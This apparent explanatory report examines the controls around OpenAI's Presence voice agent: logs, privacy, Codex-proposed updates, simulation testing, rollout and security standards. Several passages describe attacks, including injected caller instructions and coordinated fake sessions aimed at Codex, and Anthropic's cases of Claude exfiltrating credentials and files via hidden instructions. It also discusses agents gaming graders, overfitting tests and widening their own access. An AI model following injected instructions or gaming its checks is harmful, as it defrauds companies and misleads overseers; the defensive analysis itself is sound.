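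The agent's credentials should not let it edit or delete log entries. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* recommends sending records to storage that prevents later changes, and calls the result a "tamper-proof audit trail". Such storage protects existing entries, but it can't show that they were accurate or that nothing was left out when they were recorded.

The same guide suggests keeping a random 10% of telemetry for routine monitoring to limit the volume of data. This may be enough to track how quickly an agent responds, but a company that sampled refund records the same way would have no entry for about 90% of refunds.

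Missing entries are easier to find when a second system keeps its own record. If the payment system shows 112 refunds for the day and the agent's log shows 110, staff know they need to trace two refunds. The telephone company should make this comparison itself and keep its own copy of the logs. The logs are evidence of how well OpenAI's product works, so OpenAI should not be the only party holding them.

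### Recordings and private data

Logs can contain more private information than the agent's job requires because callers volunteer it. Someone disputing a bill may mention a divorce or read out a full card number. OpenAI advertises Presence for insurance claims and for employees' questions about leave, benefits and payroll, so some logs are likely to contain details of injuries, illnesses and salaries.

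OpenAI's standard data processing addendum seems a poor fit for such uses. In the version in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI states that "no sensitive data is intended to be transferred" unless a user includes it unexpectedly. But callers to an injury-claims line can be expected to give health information. A Presence customer may have different terms, and a company that handles claims should make sure it has them.

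Session logs can also undo the benefit of narrow access. The billing agent may be able to open only one caller's invoices at a time, but an employee who can search every log could see information from 100,000 sessions. Least privilege should therefore also apply to the people who read logs. Quality reviewers could receive masked transcripts, while investigators could open the full record of a particular case and give a reason. The software should record each time someone opens a full record.

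Masking removes or hides private details. Software can find card numbers fairly easily because they follow a pattern, but a caller's description of a family illness is harder to detect. Too much masking can destroy evidence. If the software deletes account numbers, reviewers cannot see that the same account received 20 refunds. The software could instead replace each account number with a code that stays the same across sessions, so reviewers could link the refunds without seeing the account number. The key that connects codes to accounts would need strict protection.

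Deciding how long to keep logs involves a similar trade-off. Deleting them after two weeks could remove the evidence of a false promise before the customer's next bill shows that the promise was false. Keeping everything for years would expose more people if someone stole the data. One compromise is to delete audio after a few months and keep the action history for longer, subject to any legal duties to keep or delete records.

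Under the addendum, OpenAI processes personal data on behalf of the company that uses the agent. The company must give callers any notices and obtain any consents that the law requires, and it is responsible for setting appropriate retention periods. OpenAI must report a data breach to the company "without undue delay". OpenAI may also use other firms to process the data, and the company has 30 days to object when OpenAI announces a new one.

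A company can also lose its session logs when its contract ends. In the May 2025 version of its standard services agreement, OpenAI promises to delete a customer's content within 30 days of termination, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. A company that stops using Presence should export its logs before then, or it may have no record to consult when a caller disputes an old refund.

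### What OpenAI learns from deployments

In the launch announcement, OpenAI says "generalized insights from every deployment" inform its research and product development and improve the product for all customers. This could benefit callers. For example, if fraudsters find a story that fools one bank's agent, OpenAI could help other banks prepare for it.

The statement is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's standard business contract. In the 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promises not to use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. OpenAI's version for US government buyers also restricts model training and other use for commercial advantage.

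Both statements could be true in several ways. Presence customers may agree to the use in their own contracts. OpenAI's engineers may learn general lessons, such as how often callers interrupt an agent, while working on a project, without taking transcripts away. The services agreement lets OpenAI use customers' feedback freely, so a bank's suggestions about the product could count as an insight. Or OpenAI may rely on statistics or on data stripped of identifying details. Its data processing addendum covers de-identified data under US privacy laws, but only where the customer permits or instructs OpenAI to process such data.

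OpenAI hasn't said what "generalized" means, whether people or models derive the insights, or whether the insights come from transcripts, quality signals or engineers' experience. It also hasn't said whether a customer can refuse, or whether any of the material is used to train models.

OpenAI's general privacy documents do not make clear whether it trains its models on data from Presence. On its enterprise privacy page, OpenAI promises not to train on business data by default, but the page dates from January 2026, before Presence, and does not list it among the products covered. The page does list the API platform, so the promise might apply if Presence runs on it. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, have a section that covers dots and another on businesses in ChatGPT, but none on Presence.

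Support work can contribute to a model's training. In a 2025 account of its own support operation, OpenAI wrote that support specialists "contribute datasets for fine-tuning", which means further training of an existing model. OpenAI was working with its own support data, so this is not evidence that it trains on other companies' sessions.

Even with names removed, a company might not want its competitors to benefit from an insight such as "customers accept a smaller refund if the agent offers it immediately." Before launch, the company should ask OpenAI to specify in the contract what information can leave the deployment, in what form and for what purpose.

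## How session logs lead to changes in a live agent

When session logs show that a Presence agent keeps making the same mistake, OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposes a fix. The fix must not make the agent worse at something else, so the company tests and approves it before it reaches all callers.

### From a gap to a new version

OpenAI describes the process only in outline. Sessions, escalations and quality signals show where an agent needs attention. Codex investigates them through a Presence plugin and suggests an update. The company's team can test the update against the version in production and then approve a controlled rollout. A deployment may also include a way to roll back the new version if it causes trouble.

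OpenAI does not define an "update". It could be a corrected policy document, a new instruction to the model, a different escalation rule or a change to the software that connects the agent to the billing system. OpenAI has not published what the plugin lets Codex do. Codex must be able to read some session data to investigate it, but it may not be able to edit the agent directly.

A similar process at another OpenAI project is much better documented. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes Tax AI, which drafts tax returns for a network of accounting firms. When an accountant corrected a draft, the software recorded the proposed value, the correction and the value in the filed return. After review, repeated corrections that pointed to a real fault became tests. Codex then looked for the cause in a workspace where it could edit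 a limited part of the product and read, but not change, the production evidence. It ran tests aimed at the fault, then regression tests to check that the change had not broken something else, and submitted the result to engineers. Unclear cases went back to the product team.

At launch, a quarter of Tax AI's returns had at least 75% of their fields correct. Six weeks later, 86% did. But each filed return provided correct answers to check Tax AI's work against. Most billing calls produce no such document, so a company using Presence has to rely more on staged tests.

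### Simulations and graders

In a simulation, a language model usually plays the customer from a script that gives it a goal and some facts. The agent answers as it would on a real call but works with test copies of the company's systems, so no real money moves. A grader then scores the conversation. OpenAI has not published how Presence builds its simulations, though SiliconANGLE reports that the product creates unusual requests to test agents.

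According to OpenAI, simulations and graders check whether the agent reached the right outcome, followed policy, used tools correctly and escalated when appropriate. For a $40 duplicate charge, the right outcome is one $40 refund. Following policy means verifying the caller first and confirming that the charge qualifies. Correct tool use means opening the right invoice and requesting the refund only once. The agent should not escalate, because nothing in the case needs a person. If the agent refunded the $40 before checking the caller's identity, it would reach the right outcome but break policy, and a grader that checked only the refund would pass it.

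Ordinary code can check the payment, the order of the tool calls and whether a handoff took place. A company usually needs a model to judge whether the agent explained the policy accurately, or whether a caller's remark about an illness was a reason to escalate. Model graders are less predictable than code, so the company should use code wherever it can write down the right answer in advance.

### A better average and a worse agent

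One of OpenAI's screenshots shows simulation results for a new annual refund policy. The following example uses the same subject with invented details.

The telephone company used to refuse refunds on annual plans after 14 days. It now refunds the unused months to anyone who cancels on its website, but in session logs the agent still quotes the old rule. Codex proposes a new policy document and an instruction for the agent to explain right away how to cancel and claim the refund. The team runs the same 1,000 simulations on both versions of the agent.

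| Type of simulation | Number | Old version passes | New version passes | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common requests | 900 | 720 (80%) | 855 (95%) | 90% |
| Edge cases, such as a change of plan during the year | 80 | 48 (60%) | 60 (75%) | 70% |
| High-risk cases, such as a line that serves a medical alarm | 20 | 19 (95%) | 12 (60%) | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 787 (78.7%) | 927 (92.7%) | None |

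The average rises by 14 points, but the new version is more dangerous. When a caller mentions a medical alarm, the old version nearly always passes the call to staff. The new version often follows its instruction and explains how to cancel, and a caller who cancels will lose the alarm.

The average hides this because it weights each group by its size. If group *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the simulations and has pass rate *p*ᵢ, the average is the sum of *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ over all groups. High-risk cases make up 2% of the simulations, so their 35-point fall lowers the average by only 0.7 points, while the improvement on common requests raises it by 13.5 points. Even if the new version had failed every high-risk case, the average would still have risen by almost 13 points.

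If each group had its own pass mark, the company would reject the new version. The old version also falls below the high-risk pass mark, so the team has a fault to fix whatever it decides about refunds. OpenAI says teams can test "higher-risk scenarios" but has not said whether companies can set separate pass marks for them in Presence.

Twenty high-risk simulations are also too few. An agent that passed all 20 could still fail up to about 14% of such cases, by the same formula used for samples of session logs. About 300 passes without a failure would lower that limit to 1%. The company should therefore make high-risk cases a much larger share of its simulations than they are of real calls. It should also vary the circumstances, because running one script 300 times shows only how the agent handles that script.

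Choosing among many proposals can also make the winner look better than it is. With 1,000 simulations and a true pass rate of 90%, chance typically moves the score by about one percentage point. If Codex produces ten versions that are no better than the current one, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Testing the winner again on simulations that Codex has never had access to removes most of this overestimate.

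### How well graders agree with people

Researchers usually test a model grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. Simple agreement can mislead. If 95 of 100 sessions are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The useless grader scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

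Recent results vary widely. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that handle several requests in one conversation, kappa was 0.68 for whether the agent completed the task and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 0.89 for agents that operate smartphone apps, based on 100 runs in which graders and people judged specific criteria. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.92 for individual steps towards a goal, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figures.

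These tests differ too much to compare exactly, but graders seem more reliable on narrow questions than on general impressions. "Did the agent state the refund amount shown in the billing system?" is a better question for a grader than "Was this a good call?" General impressions can also mislead. In *ToolTurns*, ranking models by quality score gave quite different results from ranking them by task completion, with a correlation of only 0.23.

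People do not always agree with each other either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether agents had succeeded in 931 runs, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. In a sample of 50 conversations in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), two experts and a model grader all agreed 82.7% of the time on whether the agent had reached the customer's goal. Before a company blames its grader, it should have two employees score the same sessions separately. If they often disagree, the policy may be unclear.

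Like guardrails, graders raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare, and this can hide a real improvement. Suppose a grader classifies 95% of good sessions and 95% of bad ones correctly. If a new version of the agent halves the true failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the share of sessions the grader marks as failures drops only from 5.9% to about 5.5%, and random variation could easily hide that change. Staff should read the high-risk simulations themselves, including some that the grader passed.

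### How closely simulated callers match real ones

Simulated customers tend to be easier to serve than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, the customer-service test, with 451 people. The agent and the 165 tasks stayed the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

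The simulated customers gave names and order numbers without being asked, and rarely became frustrated. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. With a prompt based on the study's findings, the overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

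Zhou and colleagues also compared people's opinions with τ-bench's automatic database check. People considered 70.6% of the runs that failed the check to be successful. Some of this disagreement probably comes from known faults in the test. But customers may also be happy with a refund that the policy forbids, so their ratings cannot replace a policy check.

An agent's success rate with simulated customers can be higher or lower than its rate with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded in simulation but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Across the full set of retail tasks, changing only the model that played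 the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

The agent also served some groups worse than others, completing 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers were a less accurate guide for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first. The agent ran on GPT-4o, so the gaps may be smaller with current models. But participants typed their requests, and a phone agent also has to handle accents and background noise. A company should check results for different groups of callers before it relies on a single pass rate.

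*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The simulated customers closely matched the people who bought, but showed more interest than the people who did not. A Presence sales agent tested on simulated customers could therefore seem persuasive in calls where real customers would have hung up.

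*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated users is really an observational study, so using one to compare two versions of an agent may be misleading. A model playing a customer fills in details that its script leaves out, and it may fill them in differently when the agent speaks differently. The new version could then face easier customers than the old one. Scripts that specify more of the customer's circumstances should reduce this problem.

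There is also evidence for simulation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found a high correlation between simulated and real scores across four versions of a deployed customer-service agent. In a live test, a card-management agent developed with simulations had a self-service rate 4.9 percentage points higher than that of a card-delivery agent. However, four versions is a small sample, and part of the difference in self-service rates may be due to the two agents' different jobs.

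Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For the telephone company, 200 ten-minute test calls would take callers about 33 hours, which is practical for a major change but not for every small correction.

### Staged rollout and rollback

OpenAI has not published the stages of a "controlled rollout". A common method is to send a small share of calls to the new version and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. The telephone company might start with 1% of its 10,000 daily calls and then move to 10%, 50% and 100%.

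Both versions should run at the same time on randomly chosen accounts, so that changes in the mix of calls affect them equally. Assigning versions by account instead of by call also prevents a customer who calls twice about a refund from getting two different answers.

A small first stage limits the harm from a mistake but may not reveal the mistake. If the new version makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 calls, the chance of seeing one in a day is about 10% when it handles 1% of calls and 63% when it handles 10%. The company should base the length of each stage on the number of relevant calls, and allow extra time for mistakes that customers notice only on their next bill.

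Rolling back restores an earlier version of the agent but does not recover money refunded by mistake or withdraw false promises. Staff have to find the affected customers in the logs and contact them. The earlier version may also be out of date. In the annual-plan example, rollback would bring back an agent that tells customers they cannot have a refund. It would be safer to send every annual-plan question to staff until a corrected version is ready.

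A complete rollback also needs the earlier model, instructions, documents and permissions. OpenAI chooses the models for Presence, so a customer should ask how long the previous model stays available. OpenAI has not published who can order a rollback or how quickly it takes effect.

### Where automated improvement can go wrong

According to SiliconANGLE, the signals Codex collects include how often an agent hands cases to people. OpenAI also cites the 15-point fall in handoffs on its phone line to promote the process. If a lower rate counts as success, Codex may propose changes that make it harder to reach a person. OpenAI's documented protection against this is the check that the agent escalated when appropriate, but OpenAI hasn't published how much weight the check has relative to other goals. Staff who receive handoffs could mark each one as necessary or unnecessary, and Codex could then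 look for ways to prevent only the unnecessary ones.

Codex can also write changes faster than people can read them. If it proposes 15 a day and a careful review takes 40 minutes, the company needs ten hours of review a day. OpenAI promises "human approval governing every change" on its product page, but it has not published what the approver sees or any limit on the number of proposals. Most testers in Anthropic's study of coding agents approved a clearly dangerous command, so approval by a hurried person may add little protection.

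A team can slow the process by making one change at a time. *Codex CLI Agent Improvement Loops* (2026), an independent developer's guide, attributes this advice to an OpenAI recipe for improving agents. Working this way keeps each review short and lets the team see which change made results better or worse. Other proposals can wait until someone has time to read them.

A fix that widens the agent's access is more dangerous. The billing agent cannot cancel contracts, so Codex might find hundreds of handoffs from customers who want to cancel annual plans and propose letting the agent cancel them. The change would probably improve the simulation results because the agent would complete more honest customers' requests. The danger would show up only if some simulated callers were trying to cancel a stranger's contract.

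OpenAI lists permissions among a deployment's controls but has not said whether Codex can propose changes to them, or whether such changes need a different approver. In Tax AI, engineers limited Codex to one layer and kept responsibility for the product's architecture. A company using Presence could similarly bar Codex from editing permissions, refund limits and approval rules. Someone responsible for security would then have to request any new access separately.

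Session logs also contain whatever callers say. A caller could dictate a "note to the system reviewer" stating that refunds no longer need approval. In a passage about network access and web search, OpenAI's Codex documentation warns that prompt injection can make Codex follow untrusted instructions. The same weakness could affect a Codex agent that reads transcripts. The damage could be greater than in a live session, where an injected instruction affects one call, because an instruction that Codex follows could end up in the version of the billing agent that answers every caller.

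An attacker could mislead Codex without giving it instructions. For example, fifty accomplices could call with the same false story, complain when the agent refuses a refund and give it low ratings. Codex might then treat the correct refusals as a gap in the policy and propose a change. OpenAI documents testing and human approval, which could stop such a change, but it describes no protection specific to hostile sessions. The approver should see the original sessions behind each proposal and check whether they come from linked or newly opened accounts. Codex should also have read-only access to the logs, as it did with Tax AI's production evidence.

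### Who tests OpenAI's agent

OpenAI supplies the agent's model, the coding agent that makes changes and the testing tools, and its engineers often lead the deployment. The customer decides whether to approve each change, but a customer reviewer who sees only a summary of the results from OpenAI's tools has little basis for refusing one.

Models from one family may share a misunderstanding. Suppose the annual plan costs $10 a month, and the refund policy covers only months that have not begun. If the agent, the model that wrote the expected answers and the grader all count the current month as unused, every simulation passes. The company then overpays by $10 per refund, or $50,000 for 5,000 refunds.

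Research only slightly supports the idea that a grader from another company is better. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that use iPhone apps, a grader based on Google's Gemini agreed with people slightly more often than one from the agent's own model family, but the comparison covered only 32 runs. The main grader disagreed with people 148 times, and was too lenient in 79 of those cases and too strict in 69. *iPrefBench* graded all its runs again with a Gemini model and got consistent results.

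The tests and pass marks probably matter more than the brand of grader. OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, and even honest engineers tend to test for the faults they have in mind. The same agent may also influence its own grading. Srinivasan and colleagues let Codex refine Tax AI's grader when the grader counted harmless differences as failures. Such changes are sometimes right, but they can also raise a score without improving the product. A person should separately approve any change to the grader, and the team should then run the revised grader on both the old and new versions of the product.

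A customer that buys a well-known testing tool may not get a tester independent of OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, a company whose tools were used by more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies to test AI systems. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for workplace agents, and to continue the open-source version. OpenAI's *Evals*, a list of guides for developers, includes a June guide to moving from OpenAI's own evaluation tool to Promptfoo. OpenAI has not said whether Presence uses Promptfoo. A customer can still run open-source software on its own computers, with its own tests and another company's model as the grader.

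There is a good case for having one supplier. OpenAI's engineers know how the models tend to fail and can trace a fault through parts of the system that an outsider may not be able to inspect. When something breaks, the customer has one company to call. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account of its own support operation that ready-made parts left its team more time for "defining what good looks like". A customer without AI specialists would probably test less if it had to assemble everything itself.

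Tax AI shows what such close cooperation can achieve, since OpenAI's engineers worked directly with the accountants who prepared the returns. But the accountants also supplied an outside standard, because they corrected the drafts as part of their ordinary work and the filed returns recorded their decisions. The telephone company can get a similar standard from its payment records, repeat calls, complaints, and staff who review sessions without seeing the grader's result.

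The company should also write some tests itself and keep them from both OpenAI and Codex. If Codex can see every test, repeated changes may make the agent better at passing those tests without improving how it handles similar calls. A private set of perhaps 300 high-risk simulations, with pass marks set before anyone sees the results, would give the approver evidence for rejecting a change that doesn't come from OpenAI. The company would need to replace the tests periodically, because each failure it reports to OpenAI reveals part of the set.

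## How the design compares with security standards and other agent controls

Three outside documents cover much of what OpenAI promises for Presence: a list of agent security risks from OWASP, guidance on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the European Union's AI Act. The first two are voluntary. The AI Act is law, but its strictest rules will apply to only some Presence deployments, and not before December 2027.

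### OWASP's list of agent risks

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security flaws, released its current Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed. Three entries matter most for a customer-service agent. In goal hijacking (ASI01), an attacker changes the agent's goal, often through prompt injection. In tool misuse (ASI02), the agent causes harm with a tool it is allowed to use, such as by refunding a correct charge. In identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), an agent inherits or gains more access than its task requires.

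The controls OpenAI describes for Presence address tool misuse best. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* recommends limiting tool permissions, authorising every high-impact action, watching for unusual tool use and keeping a full record of tool calls. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, but this is ordinary advice, and OpenAI names a control for each part of it. OpenAI says less about goal hijacking. It does not mention prompt injection in its announcement, help article or product page for Presence, although a guardrail might detect some attempts.

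PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes a form of identity abuse in which agents keep credentials from one session and misuse them in a later one. On a billing line, the next caller could inherit the previous caller's verified status. Identity abuse can also occur when an agent with broad access gives all of it to a helper for a narrow task. If the voice model in Presence delegates tool calls to a second model, a customer should ask what access the second model receives.

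OWASP also recommends "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This differs from least privilege, which limits an agent's permissions, and Presence has controls for both. For example, if a billing agent can refund up to $100, requiring a supervisor to approve refunds over $50 reduces its autonomy but doesn't change its permissions.

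A product that addressed all ten entries could still be unsafe. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* points out that OWASP's lists overlap and that none is a complete checklist or a guarantee.

### Identity and credentials

NIST has written more about agent identity than about any other subject compared here, while OpenAI has published the least about it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. If an agent uses an employee's login, investigators cannot tell which of them issued a refund.

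NIST also warns against long-lived keys. Anyone who copies one can use it, and developers often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. If a thief copied a key that opens every account at the telephone company and read 30 invoices a minute, the thief could read 864,000 invoices in 20 days if nobody noticed. A copied token that opens one caller's account for ten minutes would expose only that customer.

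A company can make a stolen token useless with a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the agent's software signs each request with a private key. The billing system accepts the token only with a matching signature, which a thief who has only the token cannot produce. Another standard, Rich Authorization Requests, allows much narrower permissions. Instead of a general "create refunds" permission, a token could permit one refund of up to $90 on invoice 2291, so a supervisor's approval would cover only that refund.

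Revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires, may not take effect immediately. Some systems check a token's digital signature without contacting the identity system that issued it, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The delay could be up to ten minutes for a ten-minute token and up to a month for a 30-day token.

On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes them as recommendations to government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The guidelines don't bind a private company that buys Presence, but the company could use them to write its contract.

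NIST has not finished its work on agents themselves. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence plans a practical guide but is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (NIST now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The latest post in NIST's series on the subject is Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on 27 October.

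NIST asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed" in the project's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). No standard exists yet, so OpenAI can hardly be blamed for not meeting one. The proposed project concentrates on agents that help employees, security teams and software developers, and leaves public-facing agents for possible later work. A Presence IT agent is therefore closer to its scope than one that answers customers' calls.

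Customers' own AI assistants will further complicate identity checks. NIST notes that companies may struggle to distinguish an agent from a person, especially when the person has shared a password with it. An assistant that can read its owner's text messages could pass the telephone company's code check. The company would know which account the caller could access, but not whether the customer had authorised that request.

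### Which deployments the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

Most of the uses OpenAI advertises for Presence are not listed in Annex III. The annex includes recruitment, decisions on promotion or dismissal, monitoring of workers' performance, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An HR agent that ranks job applicants would be covered, but one that explains parental leave probably would not. An agent that processes storm damage claims is probably not covered either, because the insurance entry concerns risk assessment and pricing.

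The agents that most threaten a company's security may not be the ones the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, does not include password resets, even though a mistaken reset can expose a lot. A company that applied strict controls only where the Act required them would leave a help-desk agent that resets passwords under-protected.

The Act treats systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's voice, as high-risk, and it already bans them in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. A company that wants its voice agent to pass angry-sounding callers to staff should therefore get legal advice first, particularly if the callers are its own employees. OpenAI has not said whether Presence analyses emotion.

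The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. OpenAI would normally be the provider of Presence, and the telephone company would be the deployer. But a deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, or by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank could become a provider by extending a support agent to score loan applications.

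Some duties already apply to agents that are not high-risk. Providers must design systems so that people know when they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio and text in a way that machines can detect. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the marking rule has applied to new systems since 2 August and to those already on the market since 2 December. Providers and deployers must also support AI literacy among staff who work with these systems, which would include supervisors who approve an agent's refunds. National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), though some countries may still have to set up their authorities.

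The three outside companies that OpenAI names are trying or considering Presence in Mexico, Japan and Australia. The EU AI Act can apply to suppliers outside the EU only if they place a system on the EU market or people use its output there, so these examples offer little evidence of whether Presence would comply.

### Records, oversight and stopping the agent

For high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs that help people trace risks and monitor the system. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A company that set Presence to delete such a system's logs after a month would break this rule, and a company that ended its contract without exporting them might break it too.

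Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A supervisor who can approve a refund but cannot take the agent offline would have too little authority to meet that standard alone.

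NIST compares careless approvals to a known attack on logins, in which an attacker sends so many sign-in requests that the account owner accepts one. It also warns that if agents can ask people for more information, a manipulated agent could ask a supervisor for a password and then impersonate the supervisor. An approval screen in Presence should therefore accept a decision and perhaps a short reason, but never credentials.

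Besides switching off the model, a safe procedure for stopping a telephone agent would send new calls to staff, tell current callers what is happening, block further tool calls, revoke the agent's credentials and check any refund in progress. Rolling back to an earlier version is not a substitute, because that version may have the same fault.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents involving highly capable agents. It recommends retaining evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and strengthening containment before the agents resume work. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, though they may also apply to deployers. The paper's definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker.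 It would therefore exclude a case where a caller persuades a billing agent to issue a false refund, so a customer-service team needs its own definition.

### The comparison, requirement by requirement

In the table, "described by OpenAI" means that OpenAI names the control in its public documents on Presence. The label does not show whether the control works well or whether every deployment has it.

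| Requirement | Yardstick | Verdict | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limited to the task | OWASP, NIST | Described by OpenAI | Only the access the job requires |
| Approval before high-impact actions | OWASP | Described by OpenAI | Approval steps under the company's rules |
| A person can take over | AI Act, Article 14 | Described by OpenAI | Escalation to a person |
| Automatic logs | AI Act, Article 12 | Described by OpenAI | Session records and action histories |
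| Logs kept for six months | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Left to each deployment | Retention defined for each deployment |
| Verification of the caller | NIST | Left to each deployment | Authentication confirmed for each deployment |
| Protection against prompt injection | OWASP, NIST | Not addressed publicly | Guardrails, with no mention of injection |
| Separate agent identity | OWASP, NIST | Not addressed publicly | Nothing |
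| Short-lived credentials | NIST | Not addressed publicly | Nothing |
| Revocation of credentials | NIST | Not addressed publicly | Nothing |
| Stop control | AI Act, Article 14 | Not addressed publicly | Rollback of new versions only |
| Tamper-resistant logs | NIST | Not addressed publicly | Nothing |
| Telling callers they are talking to AI | AI Act, Article 50 | Not addressed publicly | Nothing |
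| Outside audit | Not generally required | Not addressed publicly | A security review, with no reviewer named |

OpenAI describes the controls that a customer-service manager would use every day, such as approvals and handoffs. Four of the eight requirements it does not address concern how an agent proves its identity and how a company revokes the agent's access or stops it. OpenAI may well address these requirements in the security documents it gives customers, so an empty entry does not prove that a control is missing, and a buyer can ask OpenAI about it.

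None of the three frameworks requires an outside audit for a typical Presence agent. Even for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, the AI Act lets most providers assess their own compliance. A company that wants an independent audit will usually have to write it into the contract.

### Anthropic's account of its own containment

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has published much more about how it limits its agents. In a May 2026 account, it describes a different boundary for each of three products. In the ordinary chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a coding agent, works on the user's computer, where a sandbox lets it write only in the project folder and blocks network access by default. Cowork, an agent for office work, originally ran in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contains only the folders the user has shared.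 Anthropic later moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine for reliability, but the agent still runs code inside it.

Anthropic attributes the differences to how well users can supervise an agent. A programmer can often judge whether a command is safe, but most office workers cannot, so Cowork has a boundary that does not depend on their judgment. By this reasoning, Presence should never rely on callers to supervise the agent, because they don't know the company's systems and some are trying to cheat the company. A supervisor reviewing a $90 refund is better placed to judge, provided the approval request shows the relevant invoices.

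Cowork also has several of the credential controls that OpenAI does not mention for Presence. The user's main credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and each session gets a token with reduced access. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own. Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users, but suspects the answer is a mixture.

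In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt listed routine steps and hid among them a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences were meant to detect departures from what the user wanted, but here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the theft. In customer service the instructions always come from the caller, so a defence based on the user's wishes would give a Presence agent little protection.

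In another case, Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product needs it. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The filter checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

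The telephone company could make the same mistake by letting its agent send invoices through an approved email system. If the agent can choose the recipient, a caller may persuade it to send an invoice to a stranger. The company should instead permit one narrow operation, such as sending the verified caller's invoice to the address already on file.

Anthropic found that well-tested standard components held up, while the parts its own engineers built tended to fail. Presence may face the same problem because each deployment needs connections to the customer's own systems. The program that checks a refund against an old billing system, for example, may be new code that nobody else uses. That program deserves the most testing, even if the model and the payment system have been very reliable.

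Strong isolation also makes agents harder to monitor. Companies' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators had to rely on exported logs afterwards. If OpenAI hosts a Presence agent, the customer's security team will probably face a similar limit, though it can still monitor every request that arrives at the customer's own billing and payment systems.

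### Controls for OpenAI's other agents

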